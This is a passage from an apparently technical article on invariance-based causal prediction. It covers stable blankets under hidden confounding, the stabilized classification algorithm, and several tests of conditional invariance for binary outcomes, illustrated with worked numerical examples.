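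The parents of $Y$ are never forbidden, so the stable blanket predicts at least as well as they do in every environment. Under faithfulness, it also predicts at least as well as any other invariant subset, because all invariant subsets are subsets of $N$. A subset with a forbidden descendant opens the path $E \to X_j \leftarrow Y$ through some manipulated child $X_j$, so it cannot be invariant. The theorem of Pfister and colleagues follows as a special case.

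The result does not cover predictors that use forbidden descendants, and these can do better when the manipulation is mild. The linear example from Pfister and colleagues, in which the environment shifts $X_2$, also has a version with a second child of $Y$. This child, $X_3$, equals $Y$ plus noise with variance 1, and the environment does not shift it. The expected squared error is 1 for the best prediction from the parent $X_1$ and 1/2 for the best prediction from the stable blanket $\{X_1,X_3\}$, in every environment. A regression on all three features, trained in an environment without a shift, gives each of them a weight of 1/3. If a new environment then shifts $X_2$ by $c$, the expected squared error is

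$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{c^2}{9}.$$

Using all the features is therefore better than using the stable blanket when the shift is smaller than about 1.2, but worse than using only the parent when the shift is larger than about 2.4. Whether the stable blanket also has the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors depends on how strong the interventions can be.

People who manipulate a feature may also base its value on new information. In the five-feature example, someone might set $X_4$ after looking at $X_1$ and $X_3$, which adds arrows from both to $X_4$. Kühne and colleagues show that such new arrows leave the stable blanket unchanged if they create no cycle and none starts at $Y$ or a forbidden descendant. An analyst can then use the training graph without guessing which arrows people will add. If either condition fails, a feature that looked safe in training may become a descendant of a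 manipulated child.

### Hidden common causes

So far, the graph had to include every common cause of its variables. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, extends the theory to graphs in which some common causes are hidden. A double-headed arrow, as in $X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$, means that a hidden variable affects both $X_1$ and $Y$.

Hidden causes enlarge even the Markov blanket. Suppose the graph is $Y \leftrightarrow X_1 \leftrightarrow X_2$, with a separate hidden cause behind each double-headed arrow. $X_2$ is independent of $Y$, but it helps predict $Y$ once $X_1$ is known, because it indicates how much of $X_1$ is due to the hidden cause unrelated to $Y$. This can continue along a chain of any length. Xiang's general description uses districts. A variable's district contains the variable itself and everything connected to it by double-headed arrows. The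 Markov blanket consists of the district of $Y$, the districts of its children, and the parents of everything in these districts.

A more serious problem is that there may be no invariant subset at all. Suppose several hospitals use the same drug, but each has its own standard dose $\delta$. Doctors give sicker patients more, and nobody records how sick a patient was at the start, $H$. The dose is $X_1 = \delta + H + \text{noise}$, and the later symptom score is $Y = H - X_1 + \text{noise}$. If $H$ has mean 0, and $H$ and the noise terms are normal with variance 1, then

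$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = -\delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1] = -\frac{X_1 + \delta}{2}.$$

The prediction depends on the hospital with or without $X_1$. Without $X_1$, it doesn't account for some hospitals treating more aggressively. With $X_1$, the same dose implies different things about the patient at different hospitals. A dose of 2 suggests an unusually sick patient where the standard dose is 0, but an average patient where the standard dose is 2. There are no other features, so no subset is invariant.

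The sum $Y + X_1$ equals $H$ plus noise, which still has the same distribution in every hospital. Kühne and colleagues mention methods that look for a function with invariant residuals. Such a method could use this fact, but a search over subsets of features cannot.

The graph for this example has $E \to X_1 \to Y$ and $X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$. Including $X_1$ in the subset opens the path $E \to X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$, and leaving it out opens the chain. The Markov blanket fails to block a path from $E$ to $Y$ if every feature on the path is a collider. Closing such a path requires leaving out one of its features and all that feature's descendants. The feature must not be a direct or indirect cause of $Y$, because leaving out a cause could open a chain. It must also have no ordinary arrow to its neighbours on the path. Xiang proves that some subset separates $E$ from $Y$ exactly when every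 such path contains a feature that meets these conditions. In the dose example, the only candidate is $X_1$, which is a cause of $Y$, so no subset separates $E$ from $Y$.

### Several candidates and no unique best

Without hidden variables, the only paths of this kind are $E \to X_j \leftarrow Y$, where $X_j$ is a manipulated child, so each path has only one feature to leave out. With hidden variables, a path may contain several features to choose from. Each choice leaves a set of features, and Xiang calls the Markov blanket of $Y$ within that set a stable frontier. Xiang uses the term "stable blanket" only when every choice gives the same frontier. In one of Xiang's eight-feature examples, one choice gives $\{X_1,X_3,X_4,X_5,X_8\}$ and another gives $\{X_1,X_5,X_6,X_7\}$.

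Kühne and colleagues show that each frontier is invariant, contains the parents of $Y$, and has the lowest risk in every environment among predictors that use only the features kept under that choice. Sometimes one frontier contains all the others and predicts best, as in the graph they suspect for their light tunnel experiment. In other cases, the graph does not determine which frontier predicts best.

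They demonstrate this with three features:

$$Y = \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_1 = aY + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = \delta_E + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

The environment sets the shift $\delta_E$. The noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Because of hidden common causes, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have correlation 1/2, and so do $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_3$. The other pairs are independent.

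The problematic path is $E \to X_2 \leftrightarrow X_1 \leftarrow Y$. An analyst can close it by leaving out $X_2$ and its descendant $X_3$, which gives the frontier $\{X_1\}$. The best prediction is then $aX_1/(1+a^2)$, with an expected squared error of $1/(1+a^2)$. The analyst can instead leave out $X_1$, which gives the frontier $\{X_2,X_3\}$. Neither feature is a cause or an effect of $Y$, but their difference, $X_3 - X_2 = \varepsilon_3$, is correlated with $Y$. The best prediction is half this difference, with an expected squared error of 3/4.

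Which frontier predicts better depends on the coefficient $a$. When $a=2$, $X_1$ responds strongly to $Y$, and $\{X_1\}$ has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.75 for $\{X_2,X_3\}$. When $a=1/2$, the error of $\{X_1\}$ is 0.80, so $\{X_2,X_3\}$ is better, with an error of 0.75. The errors are equal at $a \approx 0.58$. The graph is the same in each case, so even an analyst who knows it perfectly has to measure how well each set predicts.

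Xiang suggests leaving out the features farthest from $Y$ on each path, because more features may then remain. This is only a rule of thumb, and here it means leaving out $X_2$, which also removes $X_3$ and leads to $\{X_1\}$, the worse choice when $a=1/2$.

The set of all three features is not invariant. $X_2$ could help estimate the noise in $X_1$, but this requires knowing the shift $\delta_E$. The two frontiers can still be combined in a way that avoids the shift, because the joint distribution of $Y$, $X_1$ and $X_3 - X_2$ is the same in every environment. The table compares the expected squared errors, including that of a simple average of the two frontiers' predictions.

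| Predictor | $a=2$ | $a=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction from $\{X_1\}$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best prediction from $\{X_2,X_3\}$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average of these two predictions | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Best prediction from $X_1$ and $X_3-X_2$ | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The last row uses the formula $3/(3a^2+4)$ from Kühne and colleagues. A method that picks a single subset cannot reach this value, because the predictor in that row uses all three features and the full set is not invariant. Averaging comes closer to it when $a=1/2$ and the two sets predict about equally well. When $a=2$, the average is worse than $\{X_1\}$ alone, so it is better to drop the weaker set first.

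## How does stabilized classification select and combine feature sets?

Stabilized classification drops the invariant feature sets that predict clearly worse than the best one and averages the classifiers built on the rest. This procedure comes from stabilized regression, in which Pfister and colleagues combined an invariance test with a filter for predictive accuracy.

### Stabilized regression

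The ideal target is the function with the lowest average squared error among all functions that equal the conditional mean of $Y$ given some invariant subset. More than one subset can lead to it. In the example with the chain $X_0 \to X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the subsets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_0, X_1\}$ are both invariant and predict equally well, because $X_0$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. In a finite sample even more subsets are plausible candidates, since the analyst has to estimate both invariance and accuracy. Stabilized regression therefore uses a weighted average over subsets:

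$$\hat f_{\mathrm{SR}}(x) = \sum_{S} \hat w_S\, \hat f_S(x_S), \qquad \sum_S \hat w_S = 1.$$

Here $\hat f_S$ is a regression on the features in $S$, fitted to the data pooled over all training environments. The sum runs over all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, but most get a weight of zero. Model averaging is common in statistics, usually with weights that depend only on how well each model fits the data. In stabilized regression, a subset must also pass a test of invariance to get a nonzero weight.

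Each feature subset $S$ gets a stability score and a prediction score. The stability score is the p-value from a test of whether the conditional mean of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all training environments, and the subset passes if the p-value reaches a cutoff. For linear models with normal noise, Pfister and colleagues suggest the Chow test, or a resampling test on the residuals if there are more than three environments. The prediction score is the negative mean squared error, so higher is better.

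The second cutoff has to separate subsets that really predict worse from those that only look slightly worse by chance. The method sets this cutoff using the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing cases from the original sample with replacement. Let $Q$ be the subset with the best prediction score among those that passed the first test. The method computes the score of $Q$ on $B$ bootstrap samples and uses the $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ quantile of these scores as the cutoff. With the suggested default of $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.01$, a subset stays unless its score is lower than about 99 percent of the bootstrap scores of $Q$. The remaining subsets get equal weight.

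The paper's pseudocode uses the $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ quantile where the text uses the $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ quantile. The two agree if the pseudocode refers to the squared error itself, as its notation suggests, because the 99th percentile of the squared error, for example, is the 1st percentile of the negative squared error with its sign reversed. An implementation needs to use one sign convention throughout.

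### Separating stable from unstable predictors

The weights also indicate which features matter. One measure of the importance of feature $j$ is the total weight of the subsets that contain it:

$$v_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \hat w_S.$$

Pfister and colleagues run the method twice, once in full and once without the invariance test. The full version should give high importance to features in the stable blanket, and the prediction-only version to features in the Markov blanket. Subtracting the full version's importance from the prediction-only version's leaves high values for features that predict $Y$ through an unstable relation.

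In the running example with the graph $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ and exact probabilities, the full version keeps only the set $\{X_1\}$, and the prediction-only version keeps only the set $\{X_1, X_2\}$. $X_1$ has importance 1 in both versions, a difference of 0. $X_2$ has importance 0 in the full version and 1 in the prediction-only version, and this difference of 1 correctly marks it as an unstable predictor.

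This comparison was meant to generate hypotheses about genes. In one analysis, the outcome was the protein level of a gene involved in making cholesterol, the possible predictors were the protein levels of other genes in mouse livers, and the two environments were a low-fat and a high-fat diet. The researchers repeatedly ran both versions on random parts of the data and plotted how often each gene had a positive importance in the full version and how often it had a positive difference. A gene that scores high only on the first measure has a stable relation to the outcome. One that scores high only on the second is predictive, but its relation to the outcome changes with diet. If a gene scores high on both, the data do not show whether its relation is stable.

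The stable blanket contains all the parents of $Y$ but can also contain other features, so a stable predictor need not be a cause of $Y$. However, if the method sorts the features correctly, no unstable feature is a direct cause of $Y$.

### The version for class labels

Kühne and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to port this idea to classification, and they adapted its name to match. Kühne had already worked on a related subject in a 2024 master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Invariance_and_Generalization_for_Classification*, whose R code is listed on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The 2026 paper does not cite the thesis and presents the method as a direct port of stabilized regression.

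The port replaces three components and leaves the rest of the procedure alone.

| Component | Stabilized regression | Stabilized classification |
|---|---|---|
| Model for each subset | Any regression method, in practice mostly least squares | Any classifier that outputs probabilities |
| Prediction score | Negative mean squared error | Negative cross-entropy |
| Invariance test | Tests for numerical outcomes | Tests for class labels |
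| Search over subsets, bootstrap cutoff, equal weights | Yes | Yes |

Stabilized regression compares only conditional means across environments, but for an outcome coded as 0 and 1 this is the same as comparing the whole conditional distribution.

The algorithm takes the features, outcome and environment label of every training case, the two cutoffs $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$, and the number of bootstrap samples $B$. It has these steps:

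1. Optionally, screen the features to reduce their number $d$.
2. For each of the $2^d$ subsets $S$, including the empty one, test the hypothesis $Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S$ and record the p-value $s_{\mathrm{inv}}(S)$.
3. Keep the subsets with $s_{\mathrm{inv}}(S) \ge \alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$. Call this collection $\hat{\mathcal I}$.
4. For each subset in $\hat{\mathcal I}$, fit a classifier $\hat f_S$ to the data pooled over all training environments.
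5. Compute the prediction score $s_{\mathrm{pred}}(S)$ of each of these classifiers.
6. Find the subset $\hat S_{\max}$ with the highest prediction score.
7. Compute the score of $\hat S_{\max}$ on $B$ bootstrap samples, and let $c$ be the $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ quantile of these scores.
8. Keep the subsets in $\hat{\mathcal I}$ with $s_{\mathrm{pred}}(S) \ge c$. Call this collection $\hat{\mathcal C}$.
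9. Give each subset in $\hat{\mathcal C}$ the weight $1/|\hat{\mathcal C}|$, and every other subset the weight 0.

The final classifier is

$$\hat f^{\mathrm{SC}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\hat{\mathcal C}|} \sum_{S \in \hat{\mathcal C}} \hat f_S(x).$$

Each $\hat f_S(x)$ is an estimated probability that $Y = 1$, so the ensemble averages probabilities rather than counting votes. To get a yes-or-no prediction, the analyst can check whether the average is above 1/2.

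Step 3 justifies the pooling in step 4. If $S$ is invariant, the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every environment, so all the data can be used to estimate it. If $S$ is not invariant, the pooled classifier learns a mixture of different relations between $X_S$ and $Y$, and that mixture depends on how many cases each environment contributed.

### Details that matter in practice

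The number of subsets to search doubles with each added feature. Seven features have 128 subsets, 15 have 32,768, and 20 have more than a million. Pfister and colleagues consider a full search infeasible beyond about 15 features. They suggest screening features by their correlation with $Y$ or by using the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. Kühne and colleagues mention logistic regression with the same kind of penalty.

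If too many features remain to test every subset, the analyst can test a random sample of subsets. In the gene analyses, Pfister and colleagues screened down to 50 genes and sampled 5,000 of the roughly 18 million subsets of at most six genes. The average then covers only the sampled subsets and may miss the stable blanket.

Screening selects features by how well they predict in the pooled data and ignores invariance, so it can easily keep an unstable feature at the expense of a stable one. Pfister and colleagues advise screening out as many features as possible without losing any that might be relevant, which is hard to judge in advance.

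The printed algorithm for stabilized classification computes the prediction score on the training data, while the main text of the paper suggests an out-of-sample score. The difference is large for flexible classifiers, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. A training score may make a subset with many features look much better than it is, and the cutoff in step 7 would then remove smaller subsets that predict new cases just as well.

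Kühne and colleagues used out-of-bag predictions to avoid this problem in their experiment with a light tunnel, a physical device with light sources and sensors. Their classifiers were random forests, which average many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. An out-of-bag prediction for a case uses only the trees whose resample did not include that case. The experiment had seven features, so they tested all 128 subsets without screening. They set both cutoffs to 0.05 without tuning and drew 250 bootstrap samples.

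The description does not specify whether step 7 refits the classifier on every bootstrap sample or only recomputes the original classifier's score. Refitting takes longer and can give a different cutoff, because it includes the uncertainty in the fit as well as in the score. The calculations below keep the original classifier and only recompute its score.

### The algorithm on the running example

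For the running example, suppose the invariance test accepts every invariant subset and rejects all others, and the classifiers have learned the exact probabilities in the pooled training data. The table gives each classifier's cross-entropy in training, where the three environments contribute equally, and at $e = 8$. For comparison, always predicting a probability of 1/2 gives a cross-entropy of 0.69.

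| Subset | Passes the ideal test | Cross-entropy in training | Cross-entropy at $e=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | no | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| $\{X_1\}$ | yes | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| $\{X_2\}$ | no | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | no | 0.41 | 0.99 |

Only $\{X_1\}$ passes step 3, so it is also the best subset in step 6. Its score is near the middle of its bootstrap scores, well above the 5 percent quantile, so it passes step 8 too. The ensemble contains only the classifier based on $X_1$. Without the invariance test, the algorithm would choose $\{X_1, X_2\}$, which has the best score in training but does worse at $e = 8$ than a constant prediction of 1/2.

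The second filter becomes useful once we bring back $W$, the second child of $Y$, which the environment does not change. Of the eight subsets, the ideal test accepts $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, W\}$, whose cross-entropies are 0.56 and 0.42. With 300 training cases and $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$, the cutoff corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 0.47, so the algorithm almost always drops $\{X_1\}$ and keeps only $\{X_1, W\}$, the stable blanket.

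With only 30 cases, the scores vary more and the cutoff is about 0.59, so $\{X_1\}$ is kept more than half the time. The ensemble then averages a good classifier with a weaker one. Its cross-entropy is 0.45, still close to the best value, but its accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent. For example, when $X_1 = 1$ and $W = 0$, the better classifier gives $Y = 1$ a probability of 0.43 and the weaker one gives it 0.75. The average is 0.59, which changes the prediction from 0 to 1.

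### Why average at all?

Invariance tests are sometimes wrong, and Pfister and colleagues argue that averaging over many subsets reduces this uncertainty. If every test were correct, the most-predictive rule, which uses only $\hat S_{\max}$, would do at least as well in this example.

Two simple facts support this. First, a predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so one bad classifier among $K$ equally weighted ones can change the ensemble's probability by at most $1/K$. Under the most-predictive rule, the bad classifier may determine the whole prediction. Second, the negative logarithm is convex, which means that for any probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that the members assign to the class that occurred,

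$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \big(-\log p_k\big).$$

The ensemble's cross-entropy is therefore never higher than the average cross-entropy of its members in any environment, including new ones. It can still be higher than the best member's.

How much this helps depends on how many of the members are bad. The tests all use the same data, so their errors tend to occur together. If the instability of $X_2$ happens not to show in a sample, several subsets that contain $X_2$ may pass at once.

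The prediction filter can also remove the protection. Suppose the test in the original running example correctly accepts $\{X_1\}$ but also wrongly accepts $\{X_2\}$. Because $\{X_2\}$ has the better training score, its bootstrap scores determine the cutoff. With 300 training cases and $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$, the cutoff corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 0.53. $\{X_1\}$ has a cross-entropy of 0.56, so it usually fails to meet the cutoff. The ensemble then contains only $\{X_2\}$, the subset that the most-predictive rule would use.

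Even if $\{X_1\}$ stays, the benefit of averaging depends on the metric. At $e = 8$, the average of the two classifiers has a cross-entropy of 0.82, much better than the 1.47 of $\{X_2\}$ alone. But its accuracy is only 31 percent, compared with 20 percent for $\{X_2\}$ and 75 percent for $\{X_1\}$, because the average is above 1/2 only when both features are 1, and this rule is usually wrong at $e = 8$.

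Averaging thus protects best against a wrongly accepted subset that predicts about as well in training as several correct ones. If the wrong subset predicts much better, as subsets with unstable features often do, selection on predictive accuracy drops the correct ones before averaging, so they cannot offset its errors.

There is little direct evidence on how much averaging contributes in practice. Pfister and colleagues claim that it improves performance, citing a comparison with instrumental variables regression, a linear method with the same target. That method does not select subsets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. In the light tunnel experiment, only one subset passed both filters, so no averaging took place.

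### When no subset passes

If the test rejects every subset, step 6 has to find the best member of an empty collection, and step 9 divides by zero. The printed algorithm does not cover this case, and neither does the pseudocode for stabilized regression.

This case is plausible. In the example of the hospitals with different standard doses, no subset is invariant, so a powerful test should reject them all. Screening can also leave no invariant subset. If the analyst in the running example kept only $X_2$, the feature that predicts best on its own, the only subsets left would be $\{X_2\}$ and the empty subset, and neither is invariant. The test can also reject the only invariant subset by chance.

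An implementation therefore needs its own rule for when no subset passes the invariance test. It could return no classifier, much as ICP yields no causal claim when it rejects every subset. This is inconvenient, but it shows that the data contradict the method's assumption. Alternatively, it could use the subset with the highest p-value, or lower $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ until some subset passes. Either option produces a classifier, but from a subset that failed the original test, and the analyst should know this before using it.

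Both methods have public code. Pfister's R package for stabilized regression is on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, according to ecosyste.ms' *StabilizedRegression-R*, and Kühne and colleagues have released the code for their experiments on GitHub. What happens when no subset passes depends on the software version, so two implementations that both follow the published steps could behave differently.

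## How can invariance be tested when the outcome is a class label?

Stabilized classification needs a p-value for every subset of features, so its result can only be as good as the test it uses. In the running example, a chi-squared test is enough because each feature takes only two values, and an analyst can compare the frequency of $Y=1$ across environments separately for each value. With continuous features, hardly any two cases share the same values, and even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain few cases. Kühne and colleagues therefore list four tests that use fitted models instead of direct comparisons. In each, the analyst discards a subset if its p-value is below $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$.

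### What a binary outcome changes

The distribution of an outcome coded as 0 and 1 is determined by $P(Y=1)$, which is also its mean. Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024) use this fact in *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* to replace a condition on the whole distribution of $Y$ with one on its mean. For a numerical outcome, the condition on the mean is weaker, because the spread can change while the mean stays the same. Du and Xiang, in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, describe stabilized regression as resting on a weaker assumption than ICP for this reason, but the two assumptions are the same when the outcome is binary.

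A binary outcome also rules out a standard check. Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024) say in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* that analysts who use ICP for regression usually choose its fast approximate test, which compares the means and variances of the residuals. Comparing variances makes sense if $Y$ is a function of its causes plus independent noise, because the noise variance is then the same for all feature values. But a binary outcome that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which depends on the features.

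Suppose $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ is 0.5 for $X=0$ and 0.9 for $X=1$ in every environment. The residual variance is 0.25 for $X=0$ and 0.09 for $X=1$. It averages 0.22 in an environment where 80 percent of cases have $X=0$, and 0.12 in one where 20 percent do. With enough data, a test for equal variances would reject $\{X\}$, even though $\{X\}$ is invariant. A residual test for class labels should therefore compare only means.

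With three or more classes, a single mean no longer determines the distribution. An analyst could code each class as a separate yes-or-no outcome and correct for the number of tests, but Kühne and colleagues treat only the binary case.

### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a feature in the conditioning set is continuous, no test of conditional independence can both keep its rate of false rejections at the chosen level and have non-trivial power (summarised by Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023, in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*). For example, a test that rejects true hypotheses at most 5 percent of the time for every possible distribution also rejects false ones at most 5 percent of the time. The result still holds if the environment label is discrete, as it is in stabilized classification.

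Suppose a digit far past the decimal point of a continuous feature $X$ is always even in one environment and odd in the other. Then $X$ determines the environment, so the label adds no further information about it, and $\{X\}$ is invariant by definition, however different the two environments look. Some rule of this kind perfectly fits any finite data set in which no two cases have the same $X$, so a test that has to allow for all such rules can never treat a difference between environments as evidence against invariance.

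Nobody expects real data to work like this, and practical tests exclude it by assuming that a model can learn the relevant relations from a reasonable number of cases. The tests make this assumption about different relations, so they go wrong in different situations.

### Tests based on residuals

The invariant residual distribution test (IRD) is the simplest of the four. The analyst fits one model $\hat f$ for the probability of $Y=1$ given $X_S$ to the data pooled over all environments, and computes the residuals $R = Y - \hat f(X_S)$. If $S$ is invariant and the model is good, the residuals average zero in every environment. A one-way analysis of variance checks this with the statistic

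$$F = \frac{\sum_e n_e (\bar R_e - \bar R)^2 / (k-1)}{\sum_e \sum_i (R_{ei} - \bar R_e)^2 / (n-k)},$$

where $k$ is the number of environments, $n_e$ the number of cases in environment $e$, $n$ the total, and $\bar R_e$ and $\bar R$ the mean residuals in environment $e$ and overall. A large $F$ means that the mean residuals differ more between environments than the scatter within them can explain. The p-value comes from the F distribution with $k-1$ and $n-k$ degrees of freedom. Despite its name, which it inherits from nonlinear ICP, this version compares only the means of the residuals.

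TRAM-GCM, which Kook and colleagues developed, adds a second model. TRAM stands for transformation model, a family that includes logistic regression as well as common models for counts, ordered categories and survival times. GCM stands for the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed in the paper with the impossibility result. The test has these steps:

1. Fit a model for $Y$ given $X_S$ and compute the residuals $R_i$.
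2. Fit a model for the environment given $X_S$ and compute its residuals, $\xi_i = e_i - \hat\mu(x_i)$. With two environments, $e_i$ is 0 or 1 and $\hat\mu(x_i)$ is the estimated probability of environment 1.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each case, $L_i = R_i\,\xi_i$.
4. Divide the mean of the $L_i$ by its standard error to get $T$, and compare $T^2$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

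If $S$ is invariant, the outcome is independent of the environment among cases with the same $X_S$, so the two residuals are uncorrelated. The test rejects invariance at the 0.05 level if $|T| > 1.96$. With $k$ environments, $e_i$ becomes a list of $k-1$ indicators, and the test uses a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

Kook and colleagues illustrate this with 500 simulated cases from two environments. They use the graph from the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, but with both features continuous. The second environment lowers $X_1$ by 1 and raises $X_2$ by 0.8. They fit a logistic regression for $Y$ and a random forest for the environment. The two sets of residuals are uncorrelated for $\{X_1\}$ and correlated for $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, even though the model with both features predicts $Y$ best.

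### Tests based on predictions

The other two tests check whether, once $X_S$ is known, the environment helps to predict $Y$ or $Y$ helps to predict the environment. If $S$ is invariant, neither helps to predict the other.

The invariant target prediction test (ITP) compares two classifiers for $Y$. One uses $X_S$ and the environment label, and the other uses $X_S$ and a randomly shuffled copy of the label. Shuffling removes the information in the label but keeps the number of inputs the same. The test measures performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with $Y=1$ gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case with $Y=0$, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

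Because both AUCs come from the same cases, their errors are correlated. DeLong's test, from 1988, takes this into account when it estimates the standard error of the difference:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{real label}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shuffled label}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

The analyst rejects invariance if shuffling significantly lowers the AUC.

The invariant environment prediction test (IEP) fits two models that predict the environment rather than the outcome, one from $X_S$ and $Y$ and the other from $X_S$ and a shuffled copy of $Y$. For each case, the analyst subtracts the first model's cross-entropy loss from the second's. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. If it is, $Y$ contains information about the environment that $X_S$ lacks, and the analyst rejects invariance.

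Both tests should use predictions for cases outside the models' training data. A flexible model can use even a shuffled variable to memorise its training data, which would hide the difference between the real variable and the shuffled one.

#### A test for storm clouds

Díaz Salas-Porras, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Causes of Pyrocumulonimbus (PyroCb)*, had earlier built a similar test to study why some extreme wildfires produce storm clouds, which make the fires less predictable and can start new ones by lightning. The outcome was whether a fire had produced such a cloud. The environment was the fire's latitude, longitude and start date, which are continuous variables rather than a label with a few values. They found no existing test for a binary outcome with continuous features and several continuous environment variables.

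They fitted one random forest to $X_S$ alone and another to $X_S$ and the environment variables, and compared the two AUCs with DeLong's test. Unlike in ITP, the smaller model left the environment out. They made all predictions with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. They kept all observations of the same wildfire in the same part. Otherwise, the model could have used the location and date to identify which fire an observation belonged to, and the environment would have appeared to matter for that reason alone.

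Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues had 28 candidate causes, too many to test every subset, so they started with all of them and repeatedly removed the one whose removal gave the highest p-value. The test still accepted a set of seven variables, including altitude, surface heat flux and humidity in the lower atmosphere. They also checked how well the shrinking sets predicted fires in regions left out of training. Removing the variables that the search ranked as unimportant hardly lowered the average AUC in those regions, and the AUC varied less from region to region.

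The result was less clear when they searched more thoroughly. They took 11 of the variables and tested all 232 subsets with at least eight of them. The test accepted 60 subsets, but no variable was in all 60, so ICP would report no causes. They attribute this to strong dependence among the variables. Such dependence would matter less for stabilized classification, which can average the classifiers from many accepted subsets. But so many acceptances could also mean that the test had little power, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the p-values alone.

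### A change that residual tests miss

Residual tests can miss a complete reversal of the relation between a feature and the outcome. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin in two environments of equal size, A and B, and the probability of $Y=1$ is as follows.

| | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean residual for $X=1$ | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
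| Mean residual for $X=0$ | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean residual overall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled model predicts 0.5 for everyone. In each environment, this prediction is too low for one value of $X$ and too high for the other, and the errors cancel. IRD compares only the numbers in the last row, so it has no power to detect the change, however large the sample.

TRAM-GCM fails for the same reason. $X$ contains no information about the environment, so the environment residual is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. The average product of the residuals is 0.15 for $X=1$ and −0.15 for $X=0$, which gives zero overall. Kook and colleagues prove that the average product is zero under invariance, but it can also be zero without invariance, as it is here. When the model for $Y$ is correct, the average product for an environment is its mean residual multiplied by its share of the data. With unlimited data, IRD and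 TRAM-GCM therefore detect the same changes.

The prediction-based tests can detect the reversal. A classifier that uses both $X$ and the environment can reach an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.50 if the label is shuffled. For IEP, adding $Y$ to $X$ lowers the cross-entropy of predicting the environment from 0.69 to 0.50. If the models give the exact probabilities, the t-statistic with 100 cases is about 3.5.

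However, these tests work only if the model lets the effect of $X$ depend on the environment. A logistic regression with only a term for $X$ and a term for the environment would predict 0.5 for all four combinations, and ITP would find no difference. Decision trees can represent the pattern because they can split on the environment and then on $X$.

Partial cancellation is more common than an exact reversal, and it occurs in the running example. The subset $\{X_2\}$ is far from invariant, since $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_2=1)$ falls from 0.79 to 0.61 across the three training environments. But $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_2=0)$ rises from 0.05 to 0.22, because more flips make both values of $X_2$ less reliable. These changes partly cancel, so the mean residuals are only −0.014, −0.004 and 0.018. With 100 cases per environment, IRD would reject $\{X_2\}$ at the 0.05 level in only about 8 percent of samples, while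 the chi-squared test that treats $X_2=0$ and $X_2=1$ separately would reject it in about 80 percent. Even with 1,000 cases per environment, IRD would reject it in only about 38 percent.

The running example is harder for residual tests than the simulation from Kook and colleagues because the environment changes how reliable $X_2$ is. In the simulation, the environment shifts $X_2$, which makes $Y=1$ less likely in the second environment at every value of $X_2$, so the residuals don't cancel out. Mean residuals are therefore unreliable when a measurement may be noisier at some sites than at others. ITP does better on $\{X_2\}$. Knowing the environment raises the best AUC from 0.80 to 0.84, which with 100 cases per environment corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.4, above the one-sided cutoff of 1.64. This again assumes that the classifiers know the exact probabilities. Classifiers that had to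 learn them from so few cases would do worse.

A residual test can also avoid cancellation by weighting the cases. The weighted generalised covariance measure of Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2022) multiplies each product $L_i$ by a weight $w(x_i)$ that depends on the features. In the coin example, a weight of 1 for $X=1$ and −1 for $X=0$ changes the average product from 0 to 0.15, and the expected $T$ with 100 cases is 7.5. The analyst has to find a suitable weight without knowing where the relation changes, and should choose it on separate data, because some weight will make almost any chance pattern look significant. Kühne and colleagues used the weighted measure in their light tunnel experiment to check whether the sensors were independent given the light settings, but they tested invariance with TRAM-GCM without weights.

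### How a poor fit leads to false rejections

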